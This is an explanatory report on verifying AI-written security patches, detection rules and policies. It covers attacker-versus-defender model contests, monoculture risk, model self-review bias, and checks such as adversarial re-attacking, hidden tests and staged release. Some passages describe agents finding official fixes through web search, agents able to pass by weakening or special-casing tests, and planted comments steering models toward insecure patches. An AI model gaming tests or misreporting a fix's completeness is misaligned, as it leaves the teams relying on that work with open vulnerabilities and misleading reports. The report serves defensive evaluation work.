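Defenders seem to do better than attackers only when success doesn't require keeping the computer working. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defense under the two stricter definitions of success, but 46 teams are too few to rule out a difference. Even under the strictest definition, a defender gets credit when the attacker failed to find a way in.

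Because all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, these matches cannot show whether an attacker with a different model would have broken in more often. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes matches in which a model called alias1 played against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten computers. These matches lasted 20 minutes, and performance was limited on all sides. Comparing them with the Sonnet matches would not isolate the effect of a shared model, because the models' abilities and the match conditions also differed.

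Heldt and colleagues came closer to testing AI-written attacks against AI-written patches. They had GPT-5.6 Sol play both sides over many rounds, and the attacker could read the defender's latest patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, but the attacker also won whenever the patch failed to build or broke the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from getting past a working patch.

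In one of the rounds the researchers reviewed, the defender stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and found a way to succeed. Another exploit still worked in 92 (18%) of the 524 periods they examined in which a defender had stopped the original exploit and the code didn't change between tests. Some of the code was unfinished, so the failure rate for submitted patches could be different.

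*ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a contest where an AI defender watches a computer's logs while an AI attacker tries to break in. At the easiest level for the attacker, the defender has no detection rules. At higher levels it has four rules, and at the highest it also has information about the attacker's usual methods. The setup supplies the rules, so the contest tests how well a model uses rules, not how well AI-written rules withstand attack. There seem to be no comparable contests for AI-written security policies.

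None of these trials isolates the effect of a shared model family. To do that, researchers would need models from two families to write defenses for the same systems and then attack both sets of defenses. Testing only one set would not be enough, because an attacker from the other family might succeed more often just by being a better model. If attackers from both families did worse against their own family's defenses than against the other's, that would be evidence of shared blind spots.

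### One gap in many organizations

Shared tools can also give many organizations the same weakness. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They called this dominance a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. The worms Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

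Geer and colleagues distinguish spare capacity from diversity. A second identical server helps if the first fails by chance, but an attack that works on one works on both. Only a different kind of system would limit the damage. An industry group that had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power published their report, which is a reason to be careful with its policy demands but doesn't weaken this point.

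Diversity can come from a single supplier. In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that copies differed, making it harder for one attack to work on all of them. Geer felt "total vindication," according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Ghanem argues that if models with similar training write, protect and test a program, a flaw that one tends to create may be one that the others tend to miss. Buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because the companies train on much of the same public code. Anyone who planted misleading examples in that code could influence all of their models at once. Ghanem acknowledges that this combined effect "has not yet been measured directly across all three roles."

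Some evidence shows that different AI products make similar security mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini the same requests for scripts that automate routine work, then used Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities. Of the 17 types it found, nine appeared in code from all three products and 14 in code from at least two. But Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, so the products may not represent three separate model families. Two scripts can also have the same type of vulnerability without containing the same mistake, and the study looked at ordinary scripts rather than defenses.

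A monoculture is dangerous because failures cluster, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 5% chance of having a particular gap in its detection rules. If the companies write their rules independently, about 50 will have the gap, and almost certainly no more than 100. If they all use the same AI-written rules, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the gap and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 in both cases, but if the shared rules have the gap, the same attack method works against every company.

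This concern applies more to detection rules and security policies than to patches for widely used software. Everyone who uses a program normally installs the same official patch, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Companies have written many of their own rules and policies separately, so moving that work to a few models could remove variety.

Seven years after helping to write the original report, Schneier (2010) criticized its argument against software monocultures in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and other protections. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Diversity is also expensive, and experts can often protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. Two suppliers add little variety, and an attacker can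 choose the weaker one.

The last objection depends on how a company uses two models. If one model writes the rules for half of its offices and another writes them for the rest, an attacker can look for the weaker half. But if one model writes every rule and another checks it, a mistake has to get past both. The check increases security only if it catches mistakes the first model missed. A company with little money may gain more from having an expert review one model's work.

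A shared tool also lets its supplier correct a mistake everywhere at once. Suppose all 1,000 companies have the gap and the supplier fixes it within two days, for a total exposure of 2,000 company-days. If 50 companies with separate rules each take 60 days to notice the gap, the total is 3,000. The shared rule looks better by this measure, but two days can be enough for a large attack. The ShinyHunters thefts took about 34 hours.

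How quickly a correction spreads also depends on what the companies share. A supplier that distributes the same detection rule to all of them can replace it everywhere within hours. Improving the model that wrote the rule does not change the copies already in use, or the patches and policies the model wrote for individual companies. Each company would have to find which of its defenses contain the mistake and replace them.

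## Can an AI model check a defense that it or another model wrote?

An AI model can help decide which AI-written defenses people should examine first, but its approval is weak evidence that a defense works. Models are most lenient when they review a patch in the conversation where they wrote it. Using a new conversation removes much of that leniency, and a reviewer from another model family tends to catch more flaws, but in both cases the reviewer can still miss what the writer missed. In several of the tests where reviewers did best, they had a correct fix or a list of criteria to compare with, which a team facing a new vulnerability usually lacks.

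A team can arrange the review in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who judges the patch |
|---|---|
| Self-review | The model that wrote it, in the same conversation |
| Fresh copy | The same model, in a new conversation |
| Other family | A model from another developer |
| Selection | One model, which picks the best of several models' patches |

The one-line patch for the photo album blocks picture 5,000 but not picture -1. When the model that wrote the patch reviews it, the conversation already contains its argument that the new line is enough. A fresh copy sees only the code, but it may overlook negative numbers for the same reason the writer did. A model from another family may or may not overlook them. If a selector also receives a patch that checks for `n < 0`, comparing the two patches reveals the missing check.

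### When the writer reviews its own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted mistakes in answers and gave them to 14 open models. The same mistake appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right result, and called the gap a blind spot:

```
blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own answer
                  / share corrected in the user's message)
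```

If a model corrects 80 of 100 mistakes in the user's message but only 28 of the same 100 in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the blind spot, since the models could correct the same mistakes when a user made them. The blind spot was smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

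The 14 models had no special training in reasoning at length, and Tsui attributes the gap to their training data. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large sets produced by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake shrank the gap by 89.3% on average. The 64.5% figure is therefore probably too high for newer reasoning models.

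Models also correct planted mistakes more easily than mistakes they made themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematical and factual answers. When the same models saw these mistakes presented as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That range is a better guide for a security team than the 64.5%, and it suggests that presenting work as someone else's helps a model catch only a small share of its real mistakes.

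### A fresh copy of the same model

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, made a similar comparison with code. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and rated how correct each patch was. The projects' tests decided which patches really were correct. The researchers then calculated how reliably the ratings separated the two groups, which amounts to asking how often a correct patch gets a higher rating than an incorrect one:

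| When the model rated its own patch | Correct patch rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 99% |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 92% |
| In the same response | 89% |

Ratings rose the most for incorrect patches, which made them harder to tell from correct ones. The researchers also planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when they reviewed it as their own earlier output.

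Moving the patch to a new conversation helped, and any team can do this. Hiding the writer's name doesn't solve the problem, because ratings in a new conversation barely changed when the researchers told a model that it had written the patch. Giving one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, more room to reason had no consistent effect either.

A team can easily miss this bias. When a model rated another model's patches, it reached 99% even in the formats where it had done worse on its own patches. Testing a reviewer on a fixed set of someone else's patches would therefore make self-review look safe.

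The 99% measures how well the ratings predict whether a patch passes a project's tests. Many patches in PatchBench and Team Atlanta's study passed such tests but left the flaw open, so the figure does not mean that a fresh copy catches 99% of bad security patches.

### A reviewer from another family

A new conversation removes the earlier discussion but not the gaps in a model's knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether a different model fills those gaps. They had 37 open models answer questions in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, then judge their own answers and those of other models. Every review took place in a new conversation. The researchers measured how much a reviewer improves the results if the team keeps only the answers it accepts:

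```
gain = share of accepted answers that are correct
       − share of all answers that are correct
```

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. A reviewer accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, 22 percentage points more than without the review. If the reviewer accepted 24 of the wrong answers instead of 12, the gain would be only 9 points.

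Models gained the least from reviewing their own answers, slightly more from reviewing those of related models, and the most from reviewing those of other model families. Models that were better at answering questions also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models. One likely reason self-review helped least is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

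The comparison may overstate the advantage of using a reviewer from another family. When the strongest models reviewed other families' work, that work came mostly from weaker models and so contained more mistakes to catch. But Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the models' solutions and found that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the models came from different families.

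The gains were largest in mathematics and logic and smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Checking a security patch probably resembles both tasks. One working exploit proves that a patch is wrong, but approving the patch requires knowing every way to reach the flaw.

Goel and colleagues found further evidence that using a checker from a different developer is not enough. Without an answer key, nine models judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that tended to make the same mistakes they did, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models make similar mistakes and also deserve high scores. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

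For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, had answered 71% of the questions correctly and that Llama-3.1-70B had answered 67% correctly. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize that an answer came from a related model, because a model that would have given the same wrong answer will usually judge it to be correct.

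### How the FLAWED graders did

FLAWED, a study of six complex vulnerabilities by Mierczuk and colleagues, combined two of these arrangements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each graded their own patches in a new conversation, and each also graded the other's patches. The two models differed systematically in how they graded their own patches, so the researchers averaged the two grades for each patch with equal weight and flagged disagreements for people to review.

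Averaging two graders' scores reduces a bias that only one of them has. If one grader rates a set of patches 10 points too high and the other rates them accurately, the average is 5 points too high. But if both graders overlook the same error, averaging their scores doesn't correct for it.

That happened with the off-by-one error in the patches for Copy Fail. According to flyingpenguin, the graders caught it in only 11% of the GPT-5.5 patches and 8% of the Claude patches that contained it. The researchers found the rest without a grader, by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected official fix.

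The graders did badly partly because the reference fix they worked from was faulty. They also did badly on Chrome, where flyingpenguin describes no such problem with the reference. Among the patches that took the right general approach, 38.5% to 41.9% moved the flaw into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean fixes.

### Reviewers with an answer key

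Models do better when they have a reliable standard to compare with. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a study of Linux kernel crashes, checked its model judge against people who had compared AI-written patches with the developers' own for 79 bugs. The judge was about 90% accurate.

A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from a rubric, a prepared list of what a correct fix must do. Researchers tested it on 115 patches for flaws in Google's internal code, all of which had passed the tests that failed before the patch. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports the results for the 70.4% of patches on which human raters were unanimous:

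| Judge's verdict | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| Valid patch | 80% |
| Invalid patch | 94% |

The judge also recognized 94% of the valid patches. Together these figures imply that it approved roughly 44 patches, about 9 of them wrongly, and rejected about 37, 2 of them wrongly. Its rejections were more reliable than its approvals. A team could send rejected patches back for another attempt and lose very few good ones, but installing every approved patch would let through about one in five of the bad ones. The judge agreed with people less often on patches that divided the human raters.

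Explaining a known failure is easier still. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a model labeled the reasons patches for faulty permission checks had failed, such as enforcing the wrong rule or missing part of the program. Three PhD students labeled 108 of the patches without seeing the model's labels, and the model matched their majority view on 416 of 432 labels (96.3%). This is good evidence that a model can sort failed patches by cause, which saves a lot of reading for whoever has to repair them. Tests had already found the failures, though, so the result does not show that the model could have spotted them itself.

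If the official fix was in a reviewing model's training data, the model may also approve a patch because it looks familiar. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) describes an experiment designed to detect this in Java patches. The researchers point one model to a line two, four or eight lines away from the flaw and have it write a patch. A second model then judges the patch before any tests run. If the models rely on memory, the researchers expect the wrong line and renamed variables to make little difference, and they expect the reviewer to judge correct patches more accurately than plausible but wrong ones.

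The paper is a plan published before the experiment, so it has no false-positive figures for the second model. The researchers planned to audit 96 surviving patches by hand to estimate how many wrong patches survive the review and the tests, which would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They cite their earlier theoretical work, which found that a reviewing model helps only if it is accurate enough. A reviewer that rejects too many good patches can leave a team worse off than if it had no reviewer.

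Misleading information can hurt a model's review as much as a correct answer helps it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested 11 model configurations from four developers as reviewers of possibly vulnerable code. Some received a false report from a static-analysis tool, a program that scans code for mistakes without running it. In the seven models added to confirm the first results, a false assurance moved verdicts toward "safe" by an average of 0.11 on the study's measure. A false alarm also moved verdicts toward "safe," by 0.06.

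This is the opposite of what security needs, because a missed flaw usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. It also suggests that a team should be careful about what it sends along with a patch. If the writer reports that the flaw is gone and that a scanner found nothing, the reviewer may be less likely to look for a flaw that remains.

### Choosing among several patches

Team Atlanta tested how well an agent could choose among patches for the 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge. The group took patches from three to ten combinations of agent and model, kept those that had passed the automated checks, and had another agent, GitHub's Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex, choose one for each crash. They told the selector that the patches had passed tests but might still be wrong, and gave no further guidance. Team Atlanta had already reviewed every patch by hand, so it could check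 the selector's choices.

Selection can only make a difference when the candidate patches differ in quality, so the researchers looked separately at crashes with at least one semantically incorrect patch. On these crashes, the selector's choices beat every individual agent for most group sizes and tied with the best agent for groups of seven and eight. Across all crashes, selection matched or beat the best agent in the group.

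Even a tie with the best agent is useful, because Team Atlanta knew which agent was best only because people had read all 630 patches, and a team with a new flaw would have to guess. The group suggests that comparing patches helps because one that adds redundant checks or changes unrelated code stands out next to a simpler one. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Groups of three candidate patches did best on average. One trial with eight candidates produced one more correct patch, but going beyond three did not reliably help, and each extra candidate adds to the cost. This may be partly because a selector needs at least one correct patch to choose from. If each candidate had an independent 70% chance of being correct, three would include a correct patch 97% of the time, so more candidates could add very little. In practice, agents tend to fail on the same flaws, so a fourth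 or fifth candidate may just repeat an earlier mistake.

Selecting among candidates cannot help when all of them are wrong. On CWE-bench, a perfect selector among Claude Opus 5.5's four attempts would have raised its success rate by 12 percentage points, but Opus failed all four attempts on a fifth of the tasks.

The selector in Team Atlanta's experiment, Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex, was also one of the ten combinations that wrote the candidate patches. A second combination used the same model. If the selector favored its own patches, a model from another family might have chosen better, but the team used the same selector throughout.

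The contest offers some support for model review. A review of its final round, also titled *SoK*, found that the more accurate systems replayed several proofs of concept, ran a fuzzer on the patched program or had a model reconsider the patch. Incorrect patches were still common, and the finding doesn't show how much model review contributed to the accuracy.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Before relying on a reviewer, a team can measure how lenient it is by giving it patches that people have already judged. Suppose it approves 95% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. If it then approves 84 of 100 new patches, the team can estimate how many are really correct:

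```
correct share = (approved − wrong ones approved)
                / (correct ones approved − wrong ones approved)

              = (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80
```

AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, describes a more elaborate version of this correction in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*. With only five sets of human-labeled answers, this version cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 models. The researchers also found that a model's leaderboard rank doesn't predict how well it rejects wrong answers, so a team can't assume that the model that writes the best defenses is also the best at checking them.

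The correction estimates how many patches are wrong but not which ones. In the example, 80 of the 100 patches are correct and 20 are wrong. The reviewer approves 76 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, and nothing in its verdicts separates the two. The obvious next step is to add a second, equally good reviewer and accept only the patches that both approve:

| Reviewers | Correct patches approved | Wrong patches approved | Patches on which the reviewers agree |
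|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76 | 8 | |
| Two with independent mistakes | 72 | 3 | 83 |
| Two with identical mistakes | 76 | 8 | 100 |

Using the two reviewers that agree on every patch is no better than using one, but the pair that disagrees on 17 patches lets through fewer than half as many wrong ones. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to tell whether both reviewers are accurate or make the same mistakes.

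Disagreement between AI ratings can at least help people decide which patches to check. In *SecProbe* (2026), two separate calls to GPT-5.6-Luna rated 353 AI-written patches from 0 to 100, given the official fix and the test results. The two ratings were within 20 points of each other for 312 patches. Experts reviewed the other 41 and judged 29 of them (71%) incomplete. Reviewing 41 patches instead of 353 saves a lot of work, but we can't tell how well disagreement identifies incomplete patches without knowing how many of the other 312 were also incomplete. Because both ratings came from the same model, they could easily agree on a patch whose flaw that model tends to miss.

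Experts in the same study also found that 8 of 100 patches that had passed the tests were incomplete. A team with limited time could have people look first at patches that a reviewer rejects or that two reviewers rate very differently. The team would still need to check the approved patches by other means. 1Password reports that Anthropic, responding to FLAWED, recommended checks that run the code instead of only inspecting it, with experts making the final decision.

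## How should defenders verify an AI-written defense before relying on it?

Defenders should test an AI-written defense against attacks and ordinary use that its writer never saw, have someone who knows the system review it, and install it in a way they can undo. For patches, the best-tested method is to keep attacking the patched program and turn every successful attack into a permanent test. In an October 2026 study, this raised the average share of hidden attacks that patches blocked from 78.1% to 84.7%. There is less evidence on human review, and the support for gradual release comes mainly from common practice. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a team may have to install the defense first and finish checking it later.

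### Checks that don't depend on the writer

A check is most useful when it doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the defense. Suppose the model that patched the photo album also writes the tests. If it accounted only for picture numbers that are too high, it will test 5,000 and 41, and its patch will pass. A fuzzer may well try -1, because it generates numbers regardless of which ones seem important.

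In response to the FLAWED study of complex vulnerabilities, Anthropic told 1Password that patch writing had outpaced patch verification, so it recommended running the code and having experts do the final review. But if the AI that wrote the patch also chooses what to run, the tests can have the same gaps as the patch.

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide for developers covers the whole process from finding flaws to installing fixes. In a summary of the guide, OpenSSF (2026) gives this advice:

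- Never accept an AI-written patch without automated tests and review by another person.
- Find flaws in one step and confirm them in another, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws.
- Run the AI several times, with different approaches, until it stops finding anything useful.
- Turn every fixed flaw into a regression test, a code-scanning rule or a fuzzing setup, so that it can't return unnoticed.
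- Keep the AI in a sandbox, require a person's approval for risky actions, and have a way to shut it down.

This advice comes from experts rather than an experiment, but some of it agrees with measured results. For example, models judged patches more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they had written them, which supports separating writing from judging.

Google has built several of these checks into OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how CodeMender now writes patches for memory flaws that the service finds in C and C++ programs. The system tests each patch in isolation to confirm that it compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests. Google's engineers then review the patch before the maintainers see it. Their review is important because 145 faulty patches in Team Atlanta's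 study passed much the same automated checks, but Google describes it as a temporary measure for the beta phase.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no number of test runs can do. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read, but ordinary software can check each step. Like the solver checks for policies, though, a proof covers only the property that somebody stated. A proof that the photo album never reads outside its memory would rule out the mistake with picture -1, but it would not reveal that a patch hides the last picture in every album.

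### Attacking the patch

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) treats every new patch as a target. In one of its examples, the developers of the Java library plexus-utils fixed a flaw in 2016 that had let an archive place files outside the folder the user had chosen. Their fix checked only whether each file's path began with the folder's name, so a folder called `album-old` counted as part of `album`. The fix stopped the reported attack, but the developers did not close the remaining gap for more than nine years.

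P2Patch uses two agents, one to attack and one to patch:

1. The attacking agent receives a description of the flaw and produces a PoC.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the PoC no longer works.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If it succeeds, the new PoC becomes a permanent test, and the patching agent must improve the patch.

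The last two steps repeat up to four times. The finished patch must then block every PoC collected along the way, pass regression checks and satisfy two human reviewers.

A control program, not the attacking or patching agent, decides whether an attack or patch has succeeded. It runs each proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and records that the attack worked, that the patch blocked it, or that the run was inconclusive. It needs the inconclusive category because a PoC also stops working when the program fails to build, which a simpler system might count as a successful patch. The control program also reverses any change that the patching agent makes to the PoCs or the attacking agent makes to the program.

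The researchers ran P2Patch with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original PoC. To measure the finished patches, the researchers used 390 other attacks that neither agent ever saw. They compared P2Patch with a single attempt by the same model, which received no PoC:

| Average share of hidden attacks blocked | Single attempt | P2Patch |
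|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks (101 flaws) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that the official fix leaves open (40 flaws) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patch. Giving the patching agent a PoC, without any later attacks, raised the first figure only to 80.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. For one flaw, the PoC led to a worse patch because the agent repaired only the route that the PoC used. The later attacks never reduced the share of hidden attacks that a patch blocked.

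P2Patch can't show that a patch is complete, and Iranmanesh and colleagues describe it as testing, not proof. In four runs, the attacking agent was still finding new gaps when it reached the limit of four rounds. About 22 of the 98 accepted patches failed to block at least one hidden attack. P2Patch cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. A team could make four single attempts for that money, but the researchers did not test whether choosing among several attempts would work as well.

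Both agents used the same model, so they may have missed some of the same gaps. Even so, the attacking agent got past patches in 31% to 47% of runs with models from four developers, which is more evidence that a model can exploit flaws it failed to repair. An attacking agent from a different model family might find more gaps, but the study did not test mixed pairs.

The researchers also found gaps in the official fixes. For 40 of the 101 flaws, at least one attack still worked after the developers' fix. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps, which supports the researchers' view that the gaps mattered. The 101 flaws are not a random sample, but the result suggests the estimate that 12% of security patches are defective may be too low for flaws like these.

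### Hiding the final tests from the writer

Testing an AI-written patch shows little if the AI has already seen the correct fix. Le and colleagues report that Claude Code found fixes through web search and version history. In another case, the agent opened a folder of build instructions where the official fix had been misplaced, and it wrote an identical patch. The researchers had given it full access to the computer to avoid errors when it built the program. They had also told it to consult that folder, so it broke no rule by opening it.

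An agent without a search tool can still download files if it can run commands and reach the internet, so closing one route to the answers is not enough. Le and colleagues recommend cutting off network access, deleting the project's version history and keeping the answers in a separate environment that the agent can't read.

A team patching a new flaw has no official fix to hide from the agent writing the patch, but it should still hide some of its tests. If the agent can see that the tests request pictures numbered 5,000, 41 and -1, it can pass by blocking only those three numbers. If it can edit the tests, it can also pass by weakening them. The team should give the agent the description of the flaw, the regression tests and perhaps one proof-of-concept exploit, and keep other attacks for the final check.

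Once the team tells the AI why its patch failed a hidden test, that test is no longer hidden. The AI needs this information to improve the patch, so the team should make the failed test a permanent visible test, as in P2Patch, and use new hidden tests for the next version.

Keeping the tests separate from the patch's writer can also cause false failures. In another case, the agent wrote a correct patch and updated a test file, as developers often do. The researchers' own test changed the same lines, so the testing software couldn't add it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one run. Le and colleagues avoid this by restoring the original test files before adding their own. They also run every PoC ten times, because some flaws depend on timing and don't appear every time.

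### Trying out rules and policies

A team can replay recorded attacks to find what a detection rule misses. A replay would have exposed the Snort rule that watched the wrong port. The recordings for the password-guessing rule should include slow guessing as well as the fast guessing that the rule describes. Some recordings should be ones the model wasn't given when it wrote the rule. When Cai and colleagues ran 200 variations of known attacks, their AI-written rules missed 12%. Replay can't test a rule against methods nobody has recorded.

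The team also needs to run the rule on ordinary logs to count false alerts. Even a test with no false alerts leaves some doubt. If a rule stays silent on n harmless events, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a company that records 10 million events a day, this means:

```
silent on 10,000 events        up to 3 / 10,000       ≈ 3,000 false alerts a day
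silent on 10 million events    up to 3 / 10,000,000   ≈ 3 false alerts a day
```

The formula assumes that future events will resemble those in the test, but one day of logs might not include a monthly backup or the accounts department's year-end work. A large set of individually good rules can also raise many false alarms, as the malware rules that Saul and colleagues selected did on later programs.

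After these tests, the rule can run on live traffic but only raise alerts. The password-guessing rule would report suspicious logins without locking any accounts, so a false alert would take an analyst a few minutes to check instead of stopping an employee's work. However, a real attack would continue until somebody reads the alert. The team can let the rule lock accounts once it produces few enough false alerts.

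A team can test a new security policy in a similar trial. The old policy stays in force while the system records which requests the new one would have refused. If the auditor opens the payroll folder during the trial, the team learns about the missing permission before the new policy locks the auditor out. The trial won't reveal excess access that nobody uses. If the new policy also lets Ben delete the reports but he never tries, the records will look normal. The team would need a solver or a set of forbidden requests to find that mistake.

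### Releasing a defense in stages

Defenders can send patches, rules and policies to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty detection update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but many of them could no longer start and needed repair by hand. If the company had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

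Staged release is good at revealing crashes and broken features, but it usually can't reveal that a flaw is still open. For example, a patch that blocks requests for picture 5,000 but not picture -1 will run without trouble at every stage. A slow release is also risky when the patch is public, because attackers can study the patch while some computers still lack it.

Before making the change, the team should decide how to undo it. Removing a faulty rule is usually simple, but returning to an older policy restores any excess access the new one removed, and removing a patch reopens the original flaw. If a patch breaks something important, the team may have to switch off the vulnerable feature until it has a better patch.

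Monitoring should continue after the last stage. A harmless test event at regular intervals can confirm that a rule still works, since a rule that never raises an alert may be broken. The team should also record which model wrote each defense, so that if it discovers a mistake typical of one model, it can find other defenses to recheck. Trail of Bits has a bot that posts every new finding and accepted patch from Patch the Planet to its staff, and a team could include the model's name in similar posts.

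### What human reviewers catch

The best evidence on how maintainers judge AI-written code concerns ordinary bugs. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

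Reviewers also reject good work. The same maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR's estimate for AI-written changes already adjusts for this strictness. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human developer would.

P2Patch gives some evidence about security patches. Two reviewers read every patch that had passed the automated checks, without knowing which model had written it:

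| Model | Patches reviewed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 92 | 26 (28%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 1 (1%) |

People can catch problems that automated checks miss, at least with some models. But the reviewers also approved the roughly 22 Haiku patches that left a hidden attack open. Their checklist covered unintended changes, weakened security controls, tampering with tests and new risks. It did not include looking for every other way to exploit the flaw, and the reviewers did not see the hidden attacks. It is probably easier to notice a harmful change in a patch than to notice that a necessary change is missing.

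OpenAI similarly tells people who write patches with Codex to read every changed source file and regression test, and to reject broad rewrites, unrelated cleanup and anything that weakens another security control. These checks are sensible, but a patch can pass them all and still leave the flaw open.

Mierczuk and colleagues want skilled engineers who know the code to oversee AI-written patches. They also warn, as quoted by Wheeler, that reviewers of complex patches may spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code." They think understanding a complex patch well enough to approve it often takes at least as much work as writing a good one.

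Whether AI saves time depends on how long a review takes and how many patches are good:

```
review time per good patch = time per review / share of patches that are good
```

Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write a patch and three to review one. If 26% of AI-written patches are good, as in FLAWED, the engineer spends about 11.5 hours on reviews for each good patch, so writing it by hand is faster. If automated checks first discard enough bad patches to raise the share of good ones to 80%, the review time falls to 3.75 hours per good patch. If each review takes eight hours instead, the AI-written patches can't save the engineer any time.

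Wheeler replies that many vulnerabilities are much simpler than those in FLAWED. Fixing these simpler ones means changing one line or a few neighboring lines, which AI is especially good at once it knows what needs fixing. Reviewers also have less to understand. The objection is therefore much weaker for routine flaws than for complex ones, where it remains strong.

Defenders may also have too many patches to review by hand. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, or about 14 a day, according to OpenSSF. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that teams should review AI-written patches like any other code change, but that the volume may force them to automate much of the work. He would prefer that the review use a different tool from the one that wrote the patch. In 90% of cases, a person might only need to confirm that the automated review looked good, leaving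 more time for doubtful patches.

A person who only confirms the automated result adds no protection when the reviewing model has missed a flaw. A team can measure this risk by having experts fully review a random sample of the approved patches. 1Password also suggests running its FLAWED software on vulnerabilities that a team has already fixed and comparing the AI-written patches with the known fixes. That would help the team estimate the risk for its own code, although a model may have been trained on the fixes if they are public.

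### Comparing the checks

Each check leaves gaps, so a team needs checks that miss different things:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Relies on a model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoC replay | Patches that miss the flaw entirely | Other ways to exploit the flaw | No | Tested |
| Regression tests | Broken features that the tests cover | Flaws left open | Only if a model writes the tests | Tested |
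| Fuzzing | Other inputs that cause a crash | Flaws that don't cause a crash | No | Tested |
| Repeated AI attacks on a patch | Other attacks on the same flaw | Attacks the model can't find | Yes, to find attacks but not to judge them | Tested |
| Solver or formal proof | Violations of a stated requirement | Wrong or missing requirements | Only if a model writes the requirement | Tested for policies |
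| Replay of recorded attacks | Rules that miss known attacks | New methods of attack | No | Small tests |
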